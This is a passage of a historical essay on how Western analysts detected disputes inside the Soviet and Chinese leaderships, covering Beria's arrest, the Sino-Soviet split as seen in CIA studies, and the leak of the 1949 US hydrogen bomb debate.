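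As an invented example of Zlotnick's rule, suppose an analyst starts with a 2 percent chance that Beria is under arrest. If he would certainly miss the opera under arrest, and would miss it one time in ten otherwise, his absence raises the chance to about 17 percent. If tanks near his house are five times as likely after an arrest, seeing them raises it to about 50 percent. If the rumour is three times as likely after an arrest, hearing it raises the chance to about 75 percent. But the rumour adds very little if people in Moscow were gossiping only because they had noticed his absence from the opera.

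On 10 July the Soviet press announced that the party had expelled Beria as an enemy of the people. It did not say when his colleagues had moved against him, and many Western observers settled on 27 June because of the opera and the tanks. On 8 August the Soviet parliament confirmed the decree removing him and revealed that it was dated 26 June. CAESAR's analysts concluded that the arrest had happened on or before that date and was probably an "inside job", not a battle.

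They were right. Beria's colleagues arrested him on 26 June in the middle of a Presidium meeting. The tanks that diplomats saw may have been guarding against trouble from his police, but they were not sent to arrest him. The Central Committee, the larger body that formally supervised the leadership, held a secret session about him from 2 to 7 July. An English translation of the transcript came out in 1992, according to Marxistarkiv, a Swedish archive.

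The study did less well at explaining why Beria fell. It gave some weight to reports that he had moved two police divisions into Moscow for a coup, which the CIA had received from at least four sources. Historians have since found no good evidence that he was about to attempt one. The story suited the men who had arrested him, and a secret party document on the case repeated it, so the sources may all have been passing on the same official version. The analysts knew about this kind of risk and admitted that, on his trial and execution, they depended completely on what the Soviet government chose to announce.

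Hindsight also makes the method look better than it was. Leaders often missed events, and the analysts who wrote in 1954 already knew which absence mattered. In late June 1953, the same signs could support only a suspicion.

### What archives and memoirs later showed

Five later cases show what outsiders could see of other disputes.

In June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev as party leader. He appealed to the Central Committee, whose members were brought to Moscow with the help of military aircraft, and won. The public announcement on 4 July named only Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and a junior ally, which made the opposition look like a small faction. Two of the unnamed opponents lost rank at the same Central Committee meeting, which gave analysts a hint. But the party did not publicly identify the last of the seven, Kliment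 Voroshilov, until 1961, so outsiders took years to learn how close Khrushchev had come to losing.

American intelligence was surprised when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. Analysts knew that he faced resistance, and had written in 1961 and 1962 that old-line party officials were unlikely to welcome some of his reforms. A CIA working group was studying the struggle that would follow his death, but the struggle came while he was still alive. The official announcement blamed his age and health, and *Pravda* attacked "harebrained" schemes without naming him. Notes of the Presidium meeting, which came out after the Soviet collapse, show colleagues attacking his rudeness, his constant reorganisations and his foreign policy. Khrushchev missed the plot too. According to his son Sergei, a former bodyguard of one of the plotters had warned the family weeks earlier, but Khrushchev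 did not take the warning seriously enough.

Lin Biao was China's defence minister and Mao's official successor when he died in a plane crash in Mongolia on 13 September 1971, apparently while fleeing. He had appeared beside Mao in public for years, which made him look secure by Pekingologists' main indicator. Within weeks outsiders noticed that China had grounded aircraft and cancelled its National Day parade, and that Lin and several senior officers had stopped appearing in public. Chinese officials confirmed his death to foreigners only in mid-1972. They accused him of plotting to kill Mao, but the most important Chinese records remain closed. Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun argued in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* (1996) that he had few policy disagreements with Mao and little interest in politics, so even the subject of the dispute is uncertain.

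The best-hidden dispute of the six concerned Afghanistan. In December 1979 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, and two of his senior officers objected to sending troops there, but the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, overruled them. American analysts had done fairly well at anticipating the invasion itself. Garthoff reports that they wrote in September that Moscow might send airborne troops and was probably considering a larger intervention. But the public did not learn of the generals' objections until 1989, when one of them, Valentin Varennikov, described them in a Soviet magazine. His account calls for some caution, because the surviving record of the 12 December decision, a short handwritten note, mentions no objections, and because after a disastrous war the generals had good reason to say they had opposed it.

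In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev and failed within three days. Outsiders had known for months what the dispute was about and who was on each side, and the CIA had warned that a coup was possible.

The table scores what outsiders knew before each dispute was settled, so it gives no credit for knowledge that came from the winners' announcement.

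| Case | Existence | Subject | Strength | In time to act | What later evidence changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beria's arrest, 1953 | No | No | No, he looked stronger than ever | No | Confirmed the date; did not support the coup story |
| Move against Khrushchev, 1957 | Partly, as known rivalries | Partly | No | No | Most of the Presidium had opposed him |
| Khrushchev's removal, 1964 | Partly, as general resistance | Partly | No | No | Colleagues complained of his conduct as well as his policies |
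| Lin Biao's fall, 1971 | No | No | No | No | The subject is still uncertain |
| General Staff's objections, 1979 | No | No | No | No | The objections came out ten years later, mostly through memoirs |
| Coup against Gorbachev, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | The plotters' plans were secret even from Gorbachev |

These six cases are famous, so they can't show how many smaller disputes outsiders caught or missed. They fit the expectation that closed governments reveal a dispute after one side has lost. The winners had to explain why Beria and Khrushchev had been removed, but Ogarkov lost the argument in 1979 and kept his job until 1984, so the leaders had nothing to explain. If that pattern is general, Kremlinology was best at detecting purges and worst at detecting ordinary disagreements, in which an expert objected, lost and kept his job.

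### Personal struggles or policy disputes?

Western observers disagreed at the time about why Beria fell. Isaac Deutscher, a biographer of Stalin, saw a fight over policy. In *The Kremlin Triumvirs* (1953), he argued that reformers had been gaining ground since Stalin's death and that the uprising in East Germany let the diehards strike back. The CAESAR study gave more weight to fear. In its account, the other leaders expected that any one man who became supreme would kill some of the rest, so they turned on Beria although they had earlier agreed with some of his policies.

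Archival research has mostly supported the second view. Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) uses Russian and Chinese sources to re-examine the power struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. Torigian argues that personal prestige, old grudges, manipulation of the rules and control of soldiers and police mattered more than policy. Historians had often described these struggles as victories of reformers over conservatives or radicals, won by offering the party elite more attractive policies.

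At the secret session on Beria, his colleagues accused him of wanting to abandon socialism in East Germany, but weeks before his arrest the Soviet leadership as a whole had ordered the East Germans to soften their policies. An outsider who took these charges to describe the real dispute would have been misled, because the winners chose them afterwards. In 1957 Khrushchev and his opponents, especially Molotov, did differ over policy, but Khrushchev survived partly because the army and the security police backed him. His side also used evidence that his opponents had approved executions under Stalin.

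After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping gradually pushed aside Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor. Torigian finds that the two men agreed on much of economic policy, and that Deng's far greater standing among veteran revolutionaries was decisive. Many accounts have instead described Hua as a rigid Maoist who stood in the way of reform. Analysts who expected economic reform to stop if Hua won would probably have been wrong.

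American intelligence also made the opposite mistake. Shryock complained of a "power fixation" among analysts who treated all politics as a struggle for power. In 1955 the Kremlinologists knew that Khrushchev and Molotov were fighting, but they didn't connect the fight with policy. Other analysts, who were following the proposed peace treaty with Austria, didn't know about the fight and were sure that Moscow would never pull back from anywhere. The Soviet Union then signed the treaty and withdrew its troops from Austria, surprising nearly everyone.

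So analysts sometimes mistook a personal struggle for a policy dispute, and sometimes overlooked a real policy disagreement within a personal struggle. Torigian's evidence can't always separate the two, because a leader who wants power may sincerely want a policy too, and participants rarely write down which mattered more. His cases are also successions, when fights over who rules should be unusually common, so we can learn less from them about disputes like the one over Afghanistan, where Ogarkov was not competing for anyone's job.

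The difference matters to a rival government that hopes to help a friendly faction by making a concession, because the winner of a personal struggle may adopt the loser's policy a few months later.

### The CIA's own verdicts

Abbott Smith was a senior officer in the office that wrote National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed judgments of the US intelligence agencies. In 1958 he reviewed the office's first seven years of work on the Soviet Union. According to Garthoff's summary, Smith found that the estimates had "wholly failed to foresee" several effects of the changes after Stalin, including the 1953 rising in East Germany, the Austrian treaty, the 1955 Soviet arms deal with Egypt and the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe. The most important errors were all political, and Smith traced them to a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. Estimators had formed a picture of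 the country and made every new event fit it.

Smith nevertheless thought it better to err on the side of expecting too little change. Garthoff finds this a surprising conclusion for an intelligence officer, who should try to avoid any slant. Such a slant would also make disputes harder to detect, because an analyst who assumes that policy will stay the same has little reason to ask whether someone in the leadership wants to change it.

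Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, was equally harsh in the early 1970s, calling the agencies' record on the subject "not particularly distinguished" in *The Prediction of Soviet Intentions*. They had failed to predict the building of the Berlin Wall, Khrushchev's removal and the timing of the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Before they had photographs of missiles in Cuba, only the CIA's director had predicted that Moscow would put them there.

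Gates thought the Soviet system itself was part of the problem. Leaders spent so much time on small crises that they probably made few long-range plans. Some policies came from deals in which one faction backed another's programme in return for a favour, and others continued until something forced a change. This fits Jervis's point that a government may not know how it would act.

Photographs, intercepts and the press revealed weapons and economic output well, but rarely showed what the leaders were thinking. Analysts relied on patterns in past behaviour, so they were slow to notice when policy changed. Gates wanted them to detect a change after the leaders had decided on it but before the leaders acted. Even then, they would be detecting it after the internal dispute had ended.

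### Did analysts read trends better than events?

Defenders of the CIA say critics judge it by the wrong standard, because nobody can reliably predict the day of a coup, but good analysts can describe the pressures that make one more likely. In *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, MacEachin collects papers from the mid-1970s onwards that described a failing economy and a society in growing trouble. The CIA expected economic failure to lead to some kind of political confrontation, though it did not predict the form or timing of the Soviet break-up.

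Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, separates warnings by time horizon. Analysts had to notice the long decline, then identify how it could cause a crisis within one to five years, and finally recognise that the end was near. Berkowitz rates their performance as generally good and sometimes outstanding. By 1989, U.S. intelligence agencies were telling the White House that angry members of the Soviet elite might attempt a coup, remove Gorbachev legally or assassinate him.

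Later evidence supports part of this defence. Some outcomes were too close for any outsider to predict with confidence. In 1984, even a skilled analyst would have needed luck to predict that a reformer would win the leadership and transform the country. Kramer (2025), in *The Soviet system, the Soviet state, and Western expertise on the USSR*, notes that Gorbachev nearly lost the leadership to Viktor Grishin in 1985 and did not take office intending radical political change.

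But MacEachin ran the CIA's Soviet office from 1984 to 1989, and Berkowitz had also worked for the agency, so neither was a neutral judge. The trends that analysts read best were also mostly economic ones, which they could follow in statistics. Smith's main complaint in 1958 was that the estimates had missed a political trend, the loosening of Stalin's system. In 1985, six years before the party lost power, the agencies described Soviet economic problems well but wrote that these would not challenge the party's control for the foreseeable future.

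Garthoff reports that the political scientist Peter Reddaway made a related criticism about the period from 1968 to 1981. Soviet leaders were proud of their growing power but anxious about weaknesses at home, and Reddaway thought the anxiety usually drove their decisions. CIA analysts tended to expect confident, expansionist leaders. If Reddaway was right, the analysts misread the leadership's general mood as well as particular events.

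Analysts understood slow changes in the economy and society better than they understood the leadership. That may be enough for a monitor who only needs to know whether a government is under strain, but it will not be enough for one who needs to know whether the defence minister will win an argument next month.

### Was 1991 easier to read?

By 1991 Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost*, or openness, had moved much of the argument into public view, and analysts no longer needed indirect clues such as the seating at the opera to learn who opposed him. Kramer describes factions within the party, the army and the security services, and unofficial newspapers with large readerships. The country had also held partly free elections. On 23 July the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya* printed an appeal to save the Soviet Union, whose signatories included Varennikov and two men who joined the coup committee a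 month later.

CIA analysts used this material well. In September 1988 Gorbachev reduced the power of the party apparatus, and MacEachin reports that the CIA had forecast the move shortly before it happened. In April 1991, in a memo called "The Soviet Cauldron", analysts described hard-liners who might seize what they saw as their last chance. Garthoff notes that the analysts also judged that a coup would probably fail. This is a rare case in which outsiders correctly judged the strength of each side, four months before the coup attempt.

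Analysts even had a good idea of the coup's timing, because the hard-liners faced a public deadline. Gorbachev planned to sign a treaty on 20 August that would give more power to the Soviet republics, and hard-liners would find it much harder to act afterwards. On 17 August, the day before the plotters acted, Gates, then deputy national security adviser, gave President George H. W. Bush a CIA briefing that warned of the danger.

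Gates and Bush later described this briefing differently, as Berkowitz shows. Gates believed that the CIA had given a warning, since it had said in advance what might trigger a coup and then reported that those conditions existed. Bush recalled that there was no specific information about what might happen or when. The CIA would have needed a source among the plotters to provide those details, and neither it nor Gorbachev had one.

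Openness had allowed an insider to pass on a more specific warning in June. Gavriil Popov, the mayor of Moscow, told the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, that senior officials were planning to remove Gorbachev, and wrote down their names. Matlock went to warn Gorbachev, who was the person best placed to stop the plot, but Gorbachev dismissed the danger.

Analysts continued to disagree as more information became available, even when they were reading the same speeches. In November 1987 most American agencies agreed that Gorbachev wanted to change the Soviet system significantly. William Odom, the director of the National Security Agency, dissented, arguing that Gorbachev was mainly purging the party to strengthen his position. Gates took a similar view and predicted that Gorbachev would probably outlast his adversaries at home and abroad.

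Warnings of a coup had also become common. Kramer writes that many Western specialists had predicted that hard-liners would oust Gorbachev, but nearly all of them were surprised by the scale and speed of the changes. Repeated predictions of a coup give a president little help in deciding when to act, even if one eventually comes true. The April memo was more useful because it identified the likely plotters' motive and assessed their chances.

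Analysts could tell more easily in 1991 than in the five earlier cases that a dispute existed, what it was about and how strong it was, and openness is the most likely reason. A single case can't prove this, since by then the CIA also had decades of experience and a large office devoted to the Soviet Union. Openness helped least in detecting the coup plot, which hard-liners still had to plan in secret even though they could criticise the treaty in a newspaper.

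## How was the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing detected, and who believed it?

The Soviet Union and China signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950 and backed the same side in the Korean War, but in March 1969 they fought each other on their border. Outsiders could see this quarrel more easily than the Kremlin's own disputes. A defeated member of the Presidium couldn't publish his side of the argument, but China had newspapers, radio stations and foreign friends. The record is also unusually complete, so historians can compare what American specialists wrote at the time, what the US intelligence agencies jointly told the president, and some of what Mao was saying in private.

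### Reading the propaganda

CIA staff found the first signs of the quarrel by translating and comparing the two countries' broadcasts and newspapers. Harold Ford, who tells the story in *The CIA and Double Demonology*, was one of the analysts who argued that a split was coming, so he has some reason to judge them favorably.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, two CIA offices pointed out that Moscow and Beijing gave different accounts of how much the Soviet Union was helping China's war effort and of China's rank among communist countries. A longer study in September 1953 examined Chinese writers' claims from 1951 that Mao had made a new contribution to Marxist theory and that other colonised countries could follow his example. Soviet writers had responded coolly. A party that sets doctrine can tell other parties what to do, so the Chinese were challenging Moscow's right to direct revolutions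 in Asia. The study described the tensions as latent but vital, and suggested that any worsening of relations might appear first in disagreements about theory.

The word "conflict" first appeared in a November 1954 study by the CIA's broadcast monitors. They thought Moscow and Beijing disagreed over how fast China should industrialise, and so stop depending on Soviet help, and how far Moscow should back China against the West in Asia.

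In 1956 the CIA set up a Sino-Soviet Studies Group. According to ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA*, it worked more like a university department than an ordinary intelligence office, and its members could propose their own questions. The group wrote the ESAU papers, named after the biblical Esau, who lost his birthright to his younger brother. The analysts struggled to get the papers read. In one preface, they explained that they had split a long study into parts so that readers would not "sigh and lay the paper aside".

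All six ESAU papers from 1959 concerned China's communes. In 1958 Mao had merged villages into huge collective settlements, and the Chinese press announced a short cut to communism that other countries could use. Soviet officials hardly mentioned it, which was a sign of disagreement because allies normally praised each other's programmes. Richard Shryock, who later mocked the excesses of Kremlinology, noticed the silence in November 1958 and concluded that the Chinese had started something too big for Moscow to ignore for long.

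### What Mao was saying in private

In September 1956 Mao apologised to a delegation of Yugoslav communists for having joined in Stalin's campaign against their country. The minutes, which the Cold War International History Project published in translation, show how much he resented Stalin. He listed four mistakes Stalin had made. In the early 1930s Stalin had imposed a strategy that destroyed most of the Chinese Communist Party's strength. During the war with Japan he had wanted the party to obey its Nationalist rivals, and after 1945 he had supported the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek. He had then suspected Mao of being a "half-hearted Tito", after the Yugoslav leader who broke with Moscow in 1948.

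Mao said that only the party's Central Committee knew that Stalin had held back the revolution and doubted Mao's loyalty. The newspapers could not print any of it yet, because "the imperialists should not be allowed to know". Five months earlier, however, the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, had listed Stalin's mistakes, including the crude way he had applied his directives about China, and the CIA's monitors had pointed out the article. American analysts therefore knew that the Chinese had a grievance and roughly what it was about, but not how bitter it was.

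Ford takes the minutes as evidence that the discord was already bitter in 1956. They are weaker evidence that the alliance was ending. Mao also called the Soviet Union good on the whole, accepted it as the centre of the communist movement and said that China ought to support it. Most of his complaints were about Stalin, who was dead and whom Nikita Khrushchev had denounced that February. Mao was also apologising to people whom Stalin had treated badly, so he had a reason to dwell on the grievances they shared. Even a spy in the room would probably have reported a resentful ally, and it would still have been reasonable to estimate that the alliance would last several more years.

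### The secret letters of 1960

In April 1960 the Chinese party journal *Red Flag* published "Long Live Leninism", a fierce attack on communists it accused of going soft. It criticised only Tito by name, so many observers doubted that it meant much for relations with Moscow. Decades later, Bo Yibo, a senior Chinese official, confirmed in his memoirs that the target was the Soviet Union.

The evidence from the following months was much clearer. In June, Soviet and Chinese delegates quarrelled at a conference in Bucharest in front of about 50 other communist parties. In July, Moscow told Beijing that it would withdraw nearly all its technicians from China within about five weeks. The CIA estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 Soviet technicians were there. Moscow withdrew them despite Chinese protests that this would damage China's economy.

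Then copies of the two parties' private letters reached Western intelligence services. The CIA's *The Sino-Soviet Dispute* (1961), the twelfth ESAU paper, devotes almost half its length to three of them. In a letter of 21 June, the Soviet party accused the Chinese of disloyalty and threatened, indirectly but clearly, to cut aid. The Chinese replied on 10 September that "truth cannot be bought", and on 5 November the Soviet party wrote back that the Chinese attitude to war was extremely dangerous. The paper also reports that at Bucharest Khrushchev had called Mao as vain as Stalin and said the Chinese were too untrustworthy to have nuclear weapons.

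The analysts could use the letters to check several years of their own inferences. The letters confirmed some disputes that they had deduced from the press and others that informants had reported. The letters also revealed disputes that nobody had noticed.

The letters got out because Moscow and Beijing were competing for the support of 81 parties around the world, whereas members of the Presidium could settle a quarrel by winning over a few colleagues. Moscow and Beijing had to send their cases in writing to dozens of people they did not control, and the intelligence services of the United States and several friendly countries obtained copies.

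### How far the agreed judgment lagged

National Intelligence Estimates, many of which the State Department has since published, needed the consent of several agencies and changed more slowly than the specialists' papers. In 1952, *Relations Between the Chinese Communist Regime and the USSR* already acknowledged that Beijing could act somewhat independently. In 1954, *Communist Courses of Action in Asia Through 1957* accepted that friction was possible but predicted that it would not harm the alliance.

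| Date | What CIA specialists wrote | What the agreed estimate concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | The two countries' propaganda differs on Soviet aid and China's rank | China accepts Soviet leadership but keeps some capability for independent action |
| 1954 | There is "conflict" over Far Eastern policy | Frictions will not impair the alliance through 1957 |
| 1956 | A first major study covers China's view of relations within the bloc | No significant weakening of ties at least through 1960 |
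| 1957 | No major new study | It is "highly unlikely" that either side will let conflicts impair solidarity |
| 1959 | Soviet leaders dislike the communes, and shared ideology matters less and less | Interests are getting harder to reconcile, but neither side has a "feasible alternative" to the alliance |
| August 1960 | The disagreement is the most bitter so far (written in May) | Forces for unity will stay stronger than forces for division for five years |
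| December 1960 | The secret letters confirm disputes on many issues (published in February 1961) | A genuine resolution of the basic differences is unlikely |
| February 1962 | A member of the studies group publishes a book on the conflict the same year | The chance of avoiding a split in 1962 is no better than even |

Six years passed between the first use of "conflict" in 1954 and the estimate of December 1960. That count is a little unfair to the estimators, because they had to predict what the two governments would do, while the early studies described differences without forecasting a break. But some analysts were treating the differences as fundamental by 1959, and the agreed judgment took another year or more.

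In May 1960 Abbot Smith, then acting head of the office that wrote the estimates, called the Chinese disagreement with Soviet policy the bitterest and most fundamental yet. His 1958 review had blamed earlier errors on a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. But Ford, who wrote the first draft of the August 1960 estimate, recalls that some members of the office's own board insisted on weakening it while the agencies were negotiating the text, and the resulting five-year forecast lasted four months.

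The letters did not settle whether the quarrel would become an open break. In August 1961 the estimate *Authority and Control in the Communist Movement* judged that the two parties were unlikely to resolve their differences for some time, but that an open rupture was "equally unlikely". There was some reason to think so, since a conference in Moscow had ended the previous December with a joint declaration. In May 1961 Isaac Deutscher, Stalin's biographer, had written in the newspaper article *Moscow-Peking Axis* that the truce was still holding and that the Chinese press had stopped its thinly veiled attacks. By December 1961, after more quarrelling at a Soviet party congress, a CIA paper called the conflict "at bottom a clash of national interests" and doubted that another compromise could cover it up.

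### Why experienced people doubted it

In spring 1962 President Kennedy asked three of the government's leading Soviet experts to comment on the February estimate. George Kennan, who had designed the policy of containing the Soviet Union and was now ambassador to Yugoslavia, expected relations between Moscow and Beijing to ease within months. According to Wang (2020), in *The Monolith Cracking*, Kennan reasoned that China's economic programmes had failed, that Khrushchev had got little from his attempts at coexistence with the West, and that the military rivalry between East and West left the two partners little choice but to "repress their differences and carry on". Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, was inclined to agree but saw "not the slightest sign" of any adjustment in the basic elements of the dispute. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador at the time, accepted the estimate's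 basic line but thought it exaggerated the likelihood of a break.

None of the three denied the dispute, but they doubted that it would end the alliance, and letters about past grievances could not prove that it would. Kennan had earlier called the breach practically impossible to overcome. His later doubt proved wrong within the year, when China accused Khrushchev of surrendering in the Cuban missile crisis and Moscow refused to take China's side in its border war with India.

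Thin evidence explains much of the doubt before 1960 that Moscow and Beijing were quarrelling. Analysts depended mainly on articles in which each side criticised the other by attacking somebody else, and their conclusions looked like guesswork to many readers. Those most confident of a coming break also relied on history. They knew that tsarist Russia had taken more than 500,000 square miles of territory claimed by China, and that Moscow had given Chiang far more military help than it gave Mao. This history made a quarrel plausible but could not show that one was under way.

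Many officials also firmly believed that the communist bloc was united. In 1958 Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, wrote that China's leaders "slavishly follow" Moscow's line. At a CIA meeting in 1960, experts on communist theory told the China analysts that they had "19th-century minds" because they saw a clash of national interests. The experts said that Marxist theory distinguished antagonistic from non-antagonistic contradictions, and that those between Moscow and Beijing were non-antagonistic. Because their theory allowed for almost any quarrel within a united bloc, hardly any speech or article could count as evidence against it.

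An invented example shows how prior belief and weak evidence combined. Suppose an official starts with a 5 percent chance that a serious split is under way, and a China specialist starts with 40 percent. If hostile articles are twice as likely during a real split, reading them raises the official's estimate to about 10 percent and the specialist's to 57 percent. If the secret letters are fifty times as likely during a real split, reading them next raises the estimates to 84 and 99 percent. But an official who thinks allies in perfect agreement would be just as likely to write these articles and letters should stay at 5 percent, no matter how many arrive.

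People who argued that there was a split could also suffer professionally. Senior officers weakened drafts, and someone in a competing office tried to have the studies group disbanded. One analyst told Ford that refusing to recant had led to a bad performance report. Kochavi (2000), in *Washington's view of the Sino-Soviet split, 1961–63*, lists bureaucratic caution, divided opinion and mental inertia among the reasons intelligence advisers were slow to call the rift permanent.

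Some officials suspected a trick. In December 1959 Vice President Nixon asked whether Khrushchev might be exaggerating the differences for show. A senior CIA officer told the National Security Council that the agencies were unanimous that the strains were genuine, but Nixon and the defence secretary asked much the same question in June 1960. James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, accepted the Soviet defector Anatoly Golitsyn's claim that the whole quarrel was a fraud, and continued to believe it for years after 1963.

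It was reasonable to ask whether the quarrel was staged, but that theory became very hard to defend after the summer of 1960. The Soviet withdrawal of thousands of technicians did real damage to China's economy, which the two governments were unlikely to accept for the sake of a deception. The harshest exchanges also took place in private letters and closed meetings, which would make little sense if the quarrel were a performance for the West. Khrushchev did mislead the Americans, but he did so by hiding the quarrel. Wang writes that at the Vienna summit in June 1961, Khrushchev argued at length for China's claims to Taiwan and a seat at the United Nations, and Kennedy came away thinking that relations between Moscow and Beijing were "very good". Soviet officials began to complain openly to Americans about the Chinese only in late 1962.

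The letters help to separate these causes because they ended the shortage of evidence without changing anything else. The agreed estimate changed within months, so the lack of evidence had probably been the main thing holding the estimators back, although the withdrawal of the technicians also influenced them. Many senior officials remained unsure for another two years, which suggests that their belief in the bloc and honest doubt about the future mattered more than the lack of evidence. Only the few who believed the quarrel was a fraud held out much longer.

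### Were the arguments available in the 1940s?

Joshua Yaphe has recently argued that there were good reasons by the late 1940s to expect Moscow and Beijing to split. If he is right, the doubts people still had in the 1950s are harder to excuse.

Outsiders had early reasons to suspect strain between Moscow and Beijing. Tito's break with Stalin in 1948 had shown that communist states could fall out, and the Chinese Communists, like the Yugoslavs, had won power largely by their own efforts. The CIA's *A Survey of Sino-Soviet Relations 1945-1955* records that Soviet editorials on China stopped appearing in early 1949 as Mao's armies advanced towards the Yangtze, and that Western observers in Moscow noticed. In April 1949 the CIA examined the prospects for Soviet control of a communist China in a paper included in the collection *Tracking the Dragon*. In early 1950, while Mao was negotiating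 in Moscow, Secretary of State Dean Acheson noted privately that Mao was said to be highly dissatisfied with Soviet demands. The rumour was right: Mao later complained that Stalin had avoided him, and that when Soviet officials suggested a sightseeing trip he had told them he would rather sleep.

But people can have good reasons to think two countries are likely to quarrel without knowing when they will. Anyone who predicted an early split in 1949 would have watched Mao sign the alliance and then send an army to Korea. Mao told the Yugoslavs that Moscow stopped treating him as a half-hearted Tito only after that intervention, so the war did improve relations for a time. There were also good reasons to expect the alliance to last, such as China's dependence on Soviet weapons and machinery. According to a paper in the State Department's volume on China for 1952–1954, one official aim of American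 policy by the early 1950s was "impairing Sino-Soviet relations". Officials evidently wanted a split and thought it was possible, but that doesn't show they had seen one begin.

So the arguments of the 1940s justified taking a split seriously from the start, and Robertson had little excuse for ruling it out in 1958. But those arguments were not strong enough to prove the 1954 estimators wrong about the next three years.

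### From a visible sign to a believed one

Outsiders did better on the four tests in this case than in most disputes inside the Kremlin. Specialists knew by 1954 that there was a dispute and broadly what it was about, and by early 1961 they had a fair idea of each side's strength. Khrushchev reportedly said that only the Albanian party supported China, but the CIA disagreed and named five other delegations that might have backed the Chinese on some issues. Different parts of the same government came to believe in the split years apart, so whether outsiders knew in time depends on which outsiders one means.

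The people with the most power to act were among the last to be convinced, partly because the evidence for a split consisted of many small signs. An analyst who read the Chinese press every day saw hundreds of them, while a vice president heard a short summary and had to take the analyst's word for the rest. The letters persuaded more people because readers could understand a threat to cut off aid without being experts in Marxist doctrine.

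Even then, officials came to accept the split at different times. In August 1960, the CIA told the National Security Council that the attempt to restore unity at Bucharest had been a complete failure. At a State Department planning meeting in January 1962, the official James Thomson thought he could almost hear the "snap and crackle of frozen minds" as his colleagues realized that the split was probably permanent. Two months later, government and outside specialists spent a day discussing what it meant for American policy, and two months after that, Kennan and Bohlen sent in their doubts. According to Wang, the Kennedy administration reached a consensus at the end of 1962, after the crises over Cuba and India.

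Those who believed in the split were also slow to act on it. A draft policy paper of June 1962 concluded that the United States could do little to promote the split but should avoid healing it. Wang argues that Kennedy mostly hoped to exploit the quarrel, partly by getting Moscow to restrain China's nuclear programme, though historians have often held that he tried to drive the two countries apart. The Vietnam War then made them look like partners again, since both were helping North Vietnam. In August 1969, after the border fighting, the estimate *The USSR and China* (1969) found it reasonable for the first time to ask whether they might soon fight a major war. By then Nixon was president and had begun to look for an opening to Beijing. Ford thinks a Republican could do this more easily than the Democrats, whose opponents had accused them for twenty years of "losing" China.

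## Did disputes over nuclear weapons show more clearly in the United States than in the Soviet Union?

Moscow and Beijing exposed their quarrel partly because each had to win over foreign communist parties that it did not control. Disputes inside one government don't involve that pressure, so comparing them across the two blocs is a better test of whether outsiders can see disagreements more easily in an open society. Disputes over nuclear weapons allow a fairly close comparison because Americans and Soviets argued over many of the same questions between 1945 and 1969, including whether anyone could survive a nuclear war and whether to build missile defences. Both governments kept much of the argument secret, and in both countries the objectors included scientists who had built the bombs.

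### The hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers what to do.

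The General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, submitted a secret report on the hydrogen bomb on 30 October 1949. None of the eight members present supported a high-priority effort to build it. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but its main objection was that the bomb could only be used to kill enormous numbers of civilians. It also asked the government to declassify enough information to explain this to the public.

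Two days later Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado argued for strict atomic secrecy in a television debate. No recording survives, but *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) quotes a transcript that a monitoring company made for the Commission. Johnson complained that scientists had a passion for telling everything they knew. As an example of what they might tell, he said they were trying to make a superbomb and wanted one with a thousand times the effect of the Nagasaki bomb. Wellerstein thinks Johnson blundered while trying to win an argument. The remark got little attention until 18 November, when the *Washington Post* put it on the front page.

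Johnson revealed the programme but misreported the dispute over it. He told viewers that American scientists were eager to build the bomb, just after the government's senior scientific advisers had recommended against it. Time's report on the rumours that followed began with tips about a secret weapon and speculation about its power.

More leaks followed, and people inside and outside the government began to argue publicly about whether to build the hydrogen bomb. The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission were also divided, with three opposed and two in favour. They told Truman in a report that they could not finally resolve the question themselves. The U.S. State Department later reproduced the report in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

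Truman was furious about the leak. When he decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the bomb, he told David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman and one of the objectors, that Johnson's remark had caused so much excitement that he had no real alternative. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced the decision. If so, the publicity hurt the objectors, because Congress and the public strongly favoured the bomb and had not read the committee's reasons for opposing it.

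On 31 January Truman announced that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. He did not mention the advisers' objections, and he secretly ordered officials to release nothing more on the subject without his approval. That spring the Commission made *Scientific American* cut an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and had 3,000 printed copies burned.

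So when Truman decided, an attentive newspaper reader knew that there was a dispute and broadly what it was about, but not how many of the government's scientists opposed the bomb. In May 1953, a *Fortune* article hostile to Oppenheimer described his opposition. Much more came out in June 1954, when the Commission published nearly 1,000 pages of testimony from the hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk.

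The transcript was revealing, but the hearing's purpose had turned an argument about policy into one about loyalty. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprinted an exchange in which Oppenheimer said that the committee's opposition could not have been unqualified and permanent. The Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, then quoted from the majority's statement, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the whole programme. Robb also produced a letter from the ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, who had missed the meeting. Seaborg had written that he deplored the prospect of a large effort but couldn't conclude that the country should not make one.

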